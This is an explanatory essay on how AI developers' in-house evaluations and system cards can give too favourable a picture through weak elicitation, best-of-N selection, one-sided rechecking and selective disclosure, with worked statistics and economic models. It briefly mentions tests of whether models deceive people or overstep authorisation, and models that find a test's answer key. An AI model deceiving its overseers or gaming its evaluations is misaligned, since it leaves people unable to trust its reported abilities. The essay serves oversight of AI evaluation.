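# How internal testing at AI developers affects the honesty of what they report

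## How AI developers test their own models and report the results

An internal evaluation is a test that a company runs on its own AI model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other large developers run dozens of them on each major model before release. Some measure useful abilities, such as writing software or answering medical questions. Others measure dangers, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a protected network, or whether it deceives the people it works for. The developer uses the results to decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. It then publishes many of the results in a system card (also called a model card or model report), which describes the tests and gives the scores. Anthropic's recent cards are more than 200 pages long.

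AI developers do most of the testing of their own models, though outsiders do some. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, states that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. So the company that gains from a release also picks the tests, runs them, interprets the scores and writes the report. The law now requires some of this reporting. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company documents its assessment of severe risks to comply with a California law on frontier AI and with the European Union's code of practice.

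### One score, from the choice of test to the system card

Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice virology questions that include images. Several people had to make decisions before that score appeared in the model's card.

The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety wrote the test, which Anthropic uses to help judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards. Here it is the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic calls a score notable if it matches the human expert average of 0.221. Mythos 5.1 and the two earlier models listed with it in the card all scored more than twice that, so the test no longer distinguishes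 between recent models when judging whether they have reached the threshold.

Developers also choose when to drop a test, and by then they know the scores. Anthropic plans to retire a test of whether models can design DNA that evades screening at gene-synthesis companies, because it doubts that a good score means the design would work in a laboratory. OpenAI retired two tests of prompt injection (hidden instructions in outside material that hijack a model) because recent models had scored close to the maximum (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). These reasons are respectable, but there is a respectable reason to drop almost any test, and a company has more cause to look for one when it dislikes the result.

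The choice of questions can also bias a comparison. OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that try to get round a model's refusals, using attacks generated specifically to defeat past GPT models. Astra refused more often than its predecessors, but OpenAI notes that low refusal rates were to be expected for the older models because the prompts targeted them. A new model that was no more resistant to jailbreaks in general would probably also have refused more often than they did. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data, which guards against the separate problem of testing a model on prompts like those it was trained on.

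Developers run tests through an evaluation harness, software that runs a fixed set of tests on a model in the same way each time and records the scores. The harness fixes the prompt template (the wording around each question), the maximum answer length, and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. It also applies the scoring rule and keeps the logs. Another team could repeat the run with a record of all this, but readers rarely get one. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same thing, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of these fields and the developers 0.0%. A score with missing settings may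 still be right, but no one can check it, and settings can matter a good deal. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* relays the caveat that results on ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle benchmark, can change with whether a system has persistent memory.

The test harness doesn't determine how hard testers try to bring out a model's full ability. This effort, called elicitation, includes giving the model better tools, more attempts and more time to think. A model that refuses to discuss viruses will score badly on virology whatever it knows. Anthropic found that refusals were lowering scores on this group of tests, so it took several of the scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version, a copy of the model without its safeguards. Where it reports the 0.58, it doesn't specify which version produced it. According to the summary earlier in the same chapter, every evaluation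 was run on the final version, which is hard to reconcile with the use of the helpful-only version. Weak elicitation is the easiest way to get a low danger score, because a team only has to stop trying a little sooner and nobody has to falsify anything. OpenAI accounts for this by treating what a single round of elicitation finds as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Developers may test a different version of a model from the one they release. During training, they save copies of the model, called snapshots or checkpoints. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, sent AI companies a questionnaire and published the answers in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). One company answered yes to having released the version it tested, then explained that it had run its evaluations on an earlier checkpoint and confirmed only the automated ones on the final model.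 That may be adequate, but most readers would assume a stricter meaning of "yes".

Developers also make choices about scoring that can change the results. Anthropic recently updated its version of the virology test to support newer models' settings for thinking and effort. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 under the old version, but they scored 0.55 and 0.59 under the new one, which reversed their order. Anthropic considers the differences too small to mean anything about weapons, and that seems right because every score is so far above the expert average. But a shift of 0.04 could change the conclusion about a model near a threshold. Outsiders can see the reversal only because Anthropic published both sets of scores.

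Staff then decide which runs count. Test environments crash, time limits expire, and a model sometimes finds the answer key. Staff can rerun such an attempt, drop it, or count it as a failure. The 0.58 is a mean over all trials, but developers also choose the number of trials. Anthropic averaged its score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, over 5 trials for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6, and 5 for Opus 4.7. More trials make an average less variable without tending to raise it, so this choice alone doesn't inflate the score. Best-of-N selection, which means testing N versions or set-ups and reporting only the best score, does inflate results. So does asymmetric follow-up, which means rechecking unwelcome results and accepting welcome ones as they stand.

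Developers then describe the score in words, and executives may act on that description. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic wrote that the virology score and the results reported with it support the view that the model may have crossed the threshold. The wording mattered more elsewhere in the card. On a test of running online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a higher risk tier. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appears saturated and uses simulated people as targets. Both reasons are fair, but the targets would also have been simulated if the model had scored low, and readers need to know whether Anthropic would have classed a low score as inconclusive too.

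When deciding whether to release a model, a developer can still choose how much weight to give a bad number that everyone can now see. The virology score put little pressure on anyone, since Anthropic already treated earlier models as past the threshold and had the safeguards running. Other thresholds leave developers more discretion. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed one by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, describes a model that had roughly reached the limits the company had set in advance on test scores for ruling out a dangerous level of skill at AI research. Anthropic still ruled out that level of skill, mainly on the basis of staff impressions and an internal survey.

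The developer writes the card last and decides which results to include, which older or rival models to show beside them, and how close to the headline the caveats appear.

### Why "unfavourable" can mean a high score or a low one

For a developer, an unfavourable result is a low score on a test of a useful ability, because customers compare scores, or a high score on a test of a dangerous one, because that can lead to delay, expensive safeguards or restricted access. A company that let its interests bias its testing would therefore test useful abilities more thoroughly than dangerous ones. For example, it would give the model the best tools and unlimited thinking time on a coding benchmark, but only a couple of quick attempts at a weapons test.

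When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 for dangerous abilities, it compiled the scores achieved by any snapshot of the model, so many of the published figures come from whichever snapshot did best. This best-of-N selection errs on the side of safety for danger scores, but it would inflate coding scores.

Hacking skill is awkward to report because it is both a danger and a selling point. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level. It had come to that conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days. OpenAI planned at the time to open the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers first. At launch, its *GPT-6 Astra* page advertised a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Publishing an unwelcome result within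 days counts in OpenAI's favour, but less than it might, because reports that a model is alarmingly good at hacking are also good publicity. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* records that a large jump in capabilities led the company not to make that model generally available, a decision that is harder to explain as marketing.

Tests of alignment (whether a model deceives people or oversteps what they have authorised) lack this tension. A low rate of misbehaviour makes a model easier to release and easier to sell. OpenAI presents Astra on the same page as the best-aligned model in the world. Since nobody has a commercial reason to want a high rate, one-sided error is most likely to go unchallenged in these results, judging by incentives alone.

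### Lies, omissions, wishful judgment and mistakes

A published score can mislead for very different reasons. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that scores 50% or more on a hacking test. It runs the test ten times. Six runs average 46% and four average 58%, so the overall average is 50.8%, but the developer reports 46% in the system card.

| Kind of misreporting | What happened to the four high runs | Evidence that would show it |
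|---|---|---|
| False statement | The author knew about all ten runs and wrote that 46% was the average of every run. | Logs that contradict the sentence, and messages showing that the author knew. |
| Selective reporting | The author wrote, truthfully, that six runs averaged 46%, and left out the other four because they were high. | A complete list of runs to set against the published ones, and signs that the score decided what went in. |
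| Motivated reasoning | Staff searched the four high runs for faults, found some, and dropped those runs in good faith. They never searched the six low ones. | Records of which runs staff checked, and a recheck of all ten by someone who cannot see the scores. |
| Honest error | A script discarded every run longer than an hour, and the successful runs happened to be long. | The script itself, written before any results, and other mistakes that hurt the company as often as they help it. |

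Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by a laxer standard when it supports the conclusion one wants, often without noticing. People who do this believe what they report, so evidence of their sincerity doesn't show whether they judged the results fairly. That depends on whether they treated high-scoring and low-scoring runs alike.

In all four stories, the system card reports the same 46%, so a reader who has only the card cannot tell which one happened. An independent test result of 51% would show that something went wrong, but not what. A full list of runs, including abandoned ones, would reveal whether the developer misstated the number of runs or left any out without disclosing it. Distinguishing motivated reasoning from honest error takes more evidence, usually from many cases, because a single honest mistake can also happen to favor the developer.

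On September 22, 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. This looks like an honest error, which the company corrected publicly. The change-log entry omits whether the scores rose or fell, but one correction would prove little either way. It would be more useful to know how often OpenAI checks for misconfigurations when it likes the scores.

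### Who runs the tests, and who hears the results

Training teams test their models all the time and use the scores to judge whether a change has helped. That gives them a reason to tune a model towards the tests, so some developers withhold certain test questions from them or have another team do the final testing.

Specialist safety teams test for the gravest risks. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 describes the process. Teams for biology, cyber and "takeoff" (AI that speeds up AI research) test the model and summarise their findings in a report, which a separate group called Alignment Stress Testing reviews and criticises. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy, and those two decide. The testers and the reviewers all work for the same company and chief executive.

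Anthropic also publishes a broader risk report every three to six months. Under the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sends the approved report and the internal feedback on it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. They normally see it after the decision, and must approve it only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to risks that other developers already create. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Sending the report to employees may do more for honesty than sending it to the board, since some of them know what the tests found.

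At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged OpenAI to end leadership's power to override the group.

Accounts differ on who does the testing under that group. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this. In both accounts, separate senior people are in charge of biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI adds that they report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. TNW gives the case for each design. A single team can assess the risks as a whole and be accountable for that assessment, while testers inside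 the product teams are closer to the engineering and harder to ignore. Testers inside the product teams are also more exposed to launch deadlines.

Outside evaluators of Opus 4.6 included the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, and Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception. Such evaluators depend on the developer for early access, and the public usually learns of their findings partly through the developer's own system card. OpenAI describes outside testing as additional evidence alongside its own assessments. It summarizes this work in system cards and supports some assessors in publishing more, but in its governance framework it says only that it "may" seek outside input. Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a risk report only when the Trust asks for one, or when the report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI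 research and omits from its public version information that readers need to judge the risk.

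## Why a team that never lies can still report too good a picture

A developer's system card can make a model look better than it is even if every sentence in the card is true. This can happen when staff publish the best of several scores, recheck only the results that alarm them, or leave out tests that nobody outside the company knows about. Statisticians, psychologists and economists have studied these habits, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much each one can skew the published results.

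### Publishing the best of several scores

Suppose a model's true score on a benchmark, meaning the average it would get over endless runs, is 70%. Scores from single runs vary around that average by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points, called the standard error. The developer runs the benchmark once with each of ten prompt templates. The templates are equally good, but their scores differ by chance, and the developer publishes the highest.

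On average, the published score will be 74.6%, which is 4.6 points, or 1.54 standard errors, above the truth. This assumes that luck follows the normal distribution (the bell curve). The chance that all ten runs fall below a given value is then the chance that one run does, raised to the tenth power, and this gives the whole distribution of the highest score. With 27 attempts, the number of Llama 4 variants that Meta tested privately on a public leaderboard, the highest score averages about 2.0 standard errors, or 6 points, above the truth. A developer that wanted a low danger score could publish the lowest of ten runs, which would average 4.6 points below the truth.

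Extra attempts also make it easier to pass a statistical test. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (Komiyama and Maehara, 2018) models a researcher who wants to promote a new algorithm and can choose which datasets to report. A result is significant at the 5% level if an algorithm with no real advantage would do that well only one time in 20. A researcher who can choose from N independent results for such an algorithm will find at least one significant result with probability 1 − 0.95^N.

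| Attempts | Expected best score above the truth, in standard errors | The same in points, if the standard error is 3 | Chance of at least one "significant" result when there is no real advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 | 23% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 | 40% |
| 27 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 75% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 | 99% |

Most of the inflation in the score comes from the first few extra attempts, and they can easily decide a comparison between rivals. If two models are equally good, and one developer publishes the best of ten runs while the other publishes its only run, the first developer comes out ahead ten times out of eleven, since each of the eleven scores is equally likely to be the highest.

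Asking for results on more datasets doesn't solve the problem. Komiyama and Maehara prove that a researcher who publishes a large number of results can almost always make a useless algorithm look significantly better, as long as those results are fewer than half of those available. Suppose the researcher has 100 results for such an algorithm and publishes the best 40. Their average will be nearly one standard deviation above zero, but it needs to be only 0.26 above to count as significant. With more results, the significance test becomes more sensitive to this selection as well as to real improvements.

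A standard error of 3 points is realistic for a noisy benchmark. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) reports that the gap between the highest and lowest of ten runs can reach 10% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. A standard error of 3 points would produce an average gap of about 9 points. Large, stable benchmarks have smaller standard errors, so the bias is proportionally smaller.

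The bias reaches the full 4.6 points only if the ten runs are independent. Ten prompts tried on the same 200 questions share some of their luck, because a model that happens to know the answers to those questions will do well with any prompt. Shared luck moves all the scores together, so it adds nothing to the bias from picking the best one. If shared luck accounts for three-quarters of the variance, the bias falls by half, to 2.3 points for ten attempts and 3 points for 27.

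Sometimes the variants really do differ, and then it makes sense to ship the one that scores best, but its published score will still tend to be too high. Suppose the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 3 points, and luck in testing adds an error with the same standard deviation. On average, the winner will score 6.5 points above the typical variant, but only half of that lead will be real, so its published score will be about 3.3 points too high.

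The developer can correct for this with little extra work by choosing the winner with one set of runs, running it again, preferably on new questions, and publishing the second score, which wasn't selected for being high. Komiyama and Maehara propose something similar for outsiders, in which an inspector collects an unselected set of results and compares its average with the published average. They tried this on 66 real datasets. By choosing among the datasets, a researcher could make logistic regression, a simple statistical method, appear better than gradient-boosted trees, which did better on most of them. The inspector could detect the selection. They also considered a stricter significance test that allows for selection, but readers have to know how many results the researcher chose from, and real improvements of moderate size also fail the test.

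A team can distort its results without meaning to. Leech and colleagues list 44 practices that can distort or obscure machine-learning results, 26 of which they class as plausibly accidental. One of the 26 is picking the best prompting strategy after seeing the scores, which can add about 10 percentage points on hard tasks. They are less forgiving of picking the most flattering evaluation harness, or of training with many random seeds (the starting numbers that fix a program's random choices) and keeping the best. In one example, the best of 10,000 seeds produced a spurious gain of 1.82% on an image-recognition benchmark. Their examples show that these practices occur, but they don't estimate how often.

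They also discuss the view that full reporting would make most of these practices harmless, because readers could make their own corrections. They object that the full record of a modern project can run to hundreds of pages, more than readers can sensibly analyse. That is a fair worry about training data and methods, but the number of attempts is a single figure, and readers could use it to make at least a rough correction for best-of-N selection.

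### Rechecking only the alarming answers

Some evidence about dangerous abilities comes from people's opinions, as when Anthropic surveyed its staff about Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose a developer surveys 16 employees on whether a model has reached a danger threshold. After careful thought, four would say yes and twelve would say no. But they answer quickly, and each first answer has a 20% chance of being the opposite of the considered one. Management can then ask some of them to reconsider. In this example, the follow-up puts no pressure on anyone and always brings out the considered answer.

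| Who gets a follow-up | Expected number of "yes" answers | Working |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.6 | 4 × 0.8 correct alarms, plus 12 × 0.2 mistaken ones |
| Everybody | 4.0 | Every answer becomes the considered one |
| Only those who said yes | 3.2 | The 2.4 mistaken alarms disappear, and the 0.8 mistaken reassurances stay |

In this example, rechecking only the alarming answers gives a more accurate count than rechecking nothing, which is part of why it's hard to object to. But it can only lower the count. If none of the 16 employees would see a danger on reflection, one-sided checking correctly gives zero, while an unchecked survey would show about three worried people. If eight would see a danger, the errors in the unchecked survey cancel out and it gives the correct eight, while one-sided checking gives 6.4. So one-sided checking is most accurate when no one would see a danger, and it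 misses more people as the number who would see one rises.

A decision rule can magnify the error. Suppose the developer has promised extra safeguards if four or more employees say yes, and exactly four would say yes on reflection. Checking everyone's answers always triggers the safeguards. Checking only the alarming answers triggers them 41% of the time, because all four employees have to say yes at the first attempt. Checking no answers triggers them 91% of the time, but would also trigger them 40% of the time if no employee really saw a danger. That false-alarm rate is a good reason to check answers, and checking everyone's avoids false alarms without introducing the bias.

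Managers who are short of time will be tempted to recheck only the alarming first answers. In the example, 43% of those are wrong, against 8% of the reassuring ones, so even someone with no stake in the outcome would find more mistakes per hour by starting with them. The bias comes from not going on to recheck the reassuring answers too.

Benchmark reruns can work the same way. Suppose the threshold on a hacking test is 50%, the model's true score is 51%, and the standard error is again 3 points. A single run will fall below the threshold 37% of the time. If the developer reruns the test whenever the first score reaches 50%, suspecting a fault, and uses the second score if it is lower, the model will pass as safe 60% of the time, because it is now flagged as dangerous only if both runs reach the threshold.

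Psychologists have found that people check unwelcome conclusions harder even when nobody tells them to. In a 1992 experiment, Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people that a paper strip would test their saliva for an enzyme deficiency. They told some that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People who were hoping for green waited a lot longer before they accepted the result, according to the psychologist Dan Gilbert, quoted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. In the same research, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards of mostly damning information, and they turned over many cards if they liked the student but only a few if they didn't.

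*The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, an influential paper by the psychologist Kunda (1990), argues that people can't simply believe whatever they like. They look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and give up the conclusion they want if they can't find one. But wanting that conclusion affects which memories and rules of inference come to mind. People don't notice this, so they have an "illusion of objectivity". A tester who has found a real bug in an alarming run has the kind of justification Kunda describes, even if nobody searched the reassuring runs for the same bug.

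The saliva experiment has a weakness. Most people think they are healthy, so a bad result was surprising as well as unwelcome, and surprising results deserve more checking. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, designed a game to separate the effect of wanting a result from the effect of expecting it. Their 84 participants watched telephones and televisions pass along a conveyor belt and judged whether they were in a telephone factory or a television factory, each of which also made a few of the other product. They could watch for as long as they liked, and they earned rewards for correct answers. Each participant had also "invested" in one type of factory and received a bonus whenever they were in it, whatever they answered, so they had a reason to hope for that factory but no reason to let the hope affect their judgment.

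Participants watched fewer items before deciding that they were in the factory they had invested in, and accepted weaker evidence for it. They misjudged 31% of the unwelcome factories and 25% of the welcome ones. A second study with 92 people found the same pattern. The researchers fitted a model in which evidence moves a person towards one conclusion or the other until they decide. People started slightly closer to the welcome answer and gave more weight to welcome evidence. More evidence would gradually correct the biased starting point, but not the unequal weighting. A gap of six percentage points is modest, and a factory game is very different from a launch meeting. But the bias appeared even though participants had only points at stake, and paying them to be accurate didn't remove it.

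Telling people beforehand that they will have to defend their judgments may help. Kunda reviewed experiments in which this warning reduced several common errors when people received it before the evidence, but had no effect when they received it afterwards. Anthropic's practice of having a separate group criticise the testers' report fits this finding, as long as the testers expect the criticism when they begin. However, the people in those experiments had no reason to prefer one answer, so we can learn less from them about testers whose employer has such a reason.

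It is also hard to show that a wish caused a particular judgment, because people usually hope for what they already believe. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes how either the wish or the belief could then explain the same behaviour. For example, a tester whose last five models were harmless has a sound reason to suspect a fault when the sixth looks dangerous. The paper cites a recent experiment that measured people's beliefs and wishes separately and found that both biased judgments of a study's quality. The difference matters a good deal for deciding whom to blame, but the survey count falls to 3.2 whether management rechecked the alarms out of hope or out of reasonable doubt. The paper adds that the bias is more common where evidence is ambiguous, as it is in many tests for dangerous abilities.

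### How much silence can hide

A developer can also leave out a bad result. In theory this should backfire. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why buyers would assume the worst when a seller keeps quiet about quality.

Imagine 100 developers whose models carry risks spread evenly from 0 (harmless) to 100. Each developer knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost. If all of them kept quiet, customers would assume an average risk of 50, so every developer below 50 would do better to publish. Customers would then know that the silent ones were between 50 and 100 and assume 75, so the developers between 50 and 75 would publish too. This would continue until only the riskiest developer had nothing to gain by publishing, and customers could work out its risk from its silence. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked, nobody would need a law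 to make developers publish bad results.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling breaks down when a silent firm may have nothing to report. Suppose that 25 of the 100 developers haven't tested their models, and that customers can't tell which. Unravelling now stops early, at a risk of about 67. The 50 tested developers below that level publish their results, and the 25 above it keep quiet. The untested models have an average risk of 50 and the hidden ones 83, so customers who reason perfectly will assume the average of the two groups, 67, for any silent developer. A developer with a risk of 80 therefore gains by staying silent. Even if only four of the 100 models were untested, 16 developers could still hide bad results.

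*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models the same mechanism among firms that sell risky products and can choose whether to investigate the risks. Firms with bad news can stay silent and pass for firms that know nothing. The firms that know nothing would like to prove it, since customers unfairly suspect them of hiding bad news, but it's hard to prove that a test never took place. Polinsky and Shavell assume that private auditors can't certify this, while a government might find out through subpoenas and sworn testimony.

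These models also assume that readers are more suspicious of silence than many people are. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which one player held private information and chose whether to disclose it to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected the other players to react, and on average their expectations were right. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough when nothing was disclosed, unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of system cards get very little such feedback, because they seldom learn what a developer left out.

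Developers with bad test results benefit from staying silent when customers are trusting. In the example with 100 developers, suppose that customers infer nothing from silence and assume the average risk of 50. Then every tested developer with a risk above 50 will keep quiet, even if all 100 have tested and everyone knows it. Even a few trusting customers may have an effect. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, a theoretical study of firms that sell products of differing safety, finds that a small fraction of buyers who always assume a product is safe raises profits for both safer and less safe products, and weakens firms' incentive to disclose.

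Outsiders can be suspicious of a missing result only if they have reason to think the test was run. They assume that a large AI developer has run its new model on the famous coding benchmarks, so a missing score there looks bad, as Grossman and Milgrom would expect. But they don't know how many prompts the developer tried on a benchmark, how many checkpoints it tested, or which internal danger tests it ran and then dropped. Unravelling may therefore push developers to publish some result for each well-known test, while doing almost nothing to stop them from publishing the best of ten attempts.

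The theory fits AI badly in other ways too. It assumes that buyers will pay less for a riskier product because it might harm them. But a hospital that buys a medical model loses little if the same model could help a stranger make a weapon, so it has little reason to penalize a developer for staying silent about weapons tests. Developers also have good reasons to withhold some details of those tests, since the details might help an attacker, and they can cite these reasons even when their real ones are bad. The theory also requires firms to be able to prove what they publish, for example by having a reputable outsider confirm it, but most published AI scores lack some of the settings needed to reproduce them.

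### Why compulsory disclosure can discourage testing

Requiring developers to publish whatever they find would help with results that already exist, but a developer under that rule may choose not to run tests that could produce bad results.

Suppose a developer earns $100 million, minus $1 million for every point of risk that customers expect, and customers read silence as a risk of 67, as in the example with 25 untested models. A developer that hasn't tested earns $33 million. One that tests has a two-in-three chance of a result good enough to publish, in which case it earns $67 million on average. Otherwise it keeps quiet and earns $33 million, just as if it had never tested. It therefore earns about $56 million on average, $22 million more than without testing, before the cost of the test.

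If the government instead makes disclosure compulsory and can enforce it, customers know that a silent developer hasn't tested. They assume the average risk of 50, and the developer earns $50 million. A developer that tests has to publish the result whether it is good or bad, so it also earns $50 million on average. Because testing doesn't raise average earnings, a developer that cares only about this year's profit will skip the test even if it costs very little.

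That example is deliberately extreme. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm that knows its product's risk can set a better price, so testing keeps some value under compulsory disclosure. But it is always worth less than under voluntary disclosure, so fewer firms test. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite had already shown in 1985 that a duty to disclose can discourage a seller from testing even when the test is free, and Shavell observed in 1994 that firms have more reason to gather information when they can keep it to themselves. Polinsky and Shavell went on to prove that either rule can be the better one for the public.

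Their case for voluntary disclosure should be less persuasive for dangerous AI abilities than for ordinary products. In their model, the benefit comes from firms that test more often, discover that their product is safer than people feared, and announce it. Firms still hide bad news, which is what the public most needs to hear about an AI system that could help someone make a weapon. But the model leaves out a benefit of private testing. Its firms use what they learn only to set prices and decide what to publish, whereas an AI developer that finds a dangerous ability can add safeguards or delay the release. If a disclosure rule discouraged developers from testing, the public would lose those precautions as well.

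How much testing developers would give up also depends on the kind of test. They can't build a competitive model without measuring its useful abilities, so they would probably keep running those tests even if they had to publish the scores. Optional research into harms is easier to cut because the product works just as well without it.

Polinsky and Shavell also consider firms that are liable for harm. If a firm must compensate its customers for all harm, however careful it was, customers no longer need to worry about the risk, and the choice of disclosure rule makes no difference. The firm still wants to know the risk because it will have to pay for any harm. This approach is less promising for AI because a catastrophe could cost more than any developer can pay, and a company that can't pay the full amount has less reason to find out how large it might be.

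A government can also require the tests themselves. Polinsky and Shavell agree that compulsory disclosure would be the right policy if regulators could perfectly control what firms investigate, but regulators rarely know enough to do that. American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for anyone heavier. Mattress makers have to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is poisonous. An AI rule that named particular danger tests would leave similar gaps. The tests it required would also be easier to run badly by accident than a brake test. A developer could use weak elicitation in a hacking test, publish the low score in full, and still meet the rule.

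## What published reports contain and omit, checked against independent tests

Outside researchers have checked developers' published results by running the same tests and comparing scores, and have read developers' reports to list what they leave out. Developers' scores on one well-known science benchmark hold up quite well, but their reports on dangers and social harms often omit information readers need to judge them.

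### Comparing developers' scores with outsiders' scores

Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of AI models, compared its scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, with the scores developers reported. It chose the best model it had already tested from each of eight developers. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed.

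| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Gap, in standard errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.06 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
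| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −1.00 | 0.32 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if only chance separated the two scores. Epoch's threshold for significance was a p-value below 0.05, and none of the gaps is close to meeting it. Epoch concludes that systematic over-estimation is rare. It also found no sign that developers had raised their scores by majority voting, in which a developer asks a model each question many times and submits its most common answer.

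The test would miss a fair amount of inflation, though. Epoch's standard errors range from 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer's score has to be about 4 to 6 points too high before the gap is significant. Publishing the best of ten independent runs would raise a score by 1.54 standard errors on average, which is less than the 1.96 needed for significance, and nearly four in five developers who did this would pass the test.

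Six of the seven developers that published their own scores reported a higher figure than Epoch's, and the average gap across all seven is 1.1 points. That is only slightly more than one standard error for an average of seven, so it could easily be due to chance. If all seven had published the best of ten independent runs, the average gap should have been about 4 points, so they probably weren't all doing that on this benchmark. Milder selection would still be hard to detect, and so would selection among runs whose random errors are mostly the same.

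A developer would also be foolish to exaggerate a GPQA score, because the benchmark is famous and anyone with access to the model can rerun it. Epoch warns that its result may not carry over to other benchmarks or to other models from the same companies.

*Evaluation Cards*, the June 2026 audit in which Reuel and colleagues found many missing settings, collects results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had published a result. Where different organisations had scored the same model on the same measure, 51.9% of the sets of scores differed by more than 5%.

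Those two figures do not show that hardly anyone checks AI scores, or that half of the checked scores are wrong. When only one party reports a score, that party is usually an outsider, not the developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, which test models on tasks with many steps, and that was the highest share among the categories the audit singles out.

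The 51.9% disagreement rate comes from 94 of 181 sets of scores, in a collection with more than 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The audit also gives a much lower rate, 7.2%, for the roughly 900 combinations of model and benchmark on which more than one party had reported. The 181 comparable sets can belong to at most 181 of those 900 combinations. Most of the rest apparently had no two scores on the same measure, and the 7.2% figure includes them as if the parties agreed. The higher figure better describes the scores that outsiders could compare, but these are a tiny and unrepresentative part of the collection.

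Chance accounts for some of the disagreement, since the 5% threshold doesn't allow for it. If a benchmark has a standard error of 3 points, as in the earlier examples, two honest organisations would get scores more than 5 points apart 24% of the time. With three organisations, the highest and lowest scores would be that far apart nearly half the time.

Other gaps are much too large to be due to chance. Three organisations published scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and they ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, Hugging Face gave Llama 3.2 a score of 20.9% and Arcadia Impact gave it 61.8%. Neither organisation made the model, so the gap is unlikely to come from a wish to flatter it. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, and the two organisations may have tested different ones. The audit's software can also confuse benchmarks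 with similar names. In a manual check of 200 of its benchmark identifications, 77.4% were correct.

A developer's test results can differ from an outsider's for innocent reasons, such as a different prompt, answer length or number of attempts. To rule these out, the outsider would have to copy the developer's set-up, and developers seldom publish enough detail for that.

### What release reports leave out about social harms

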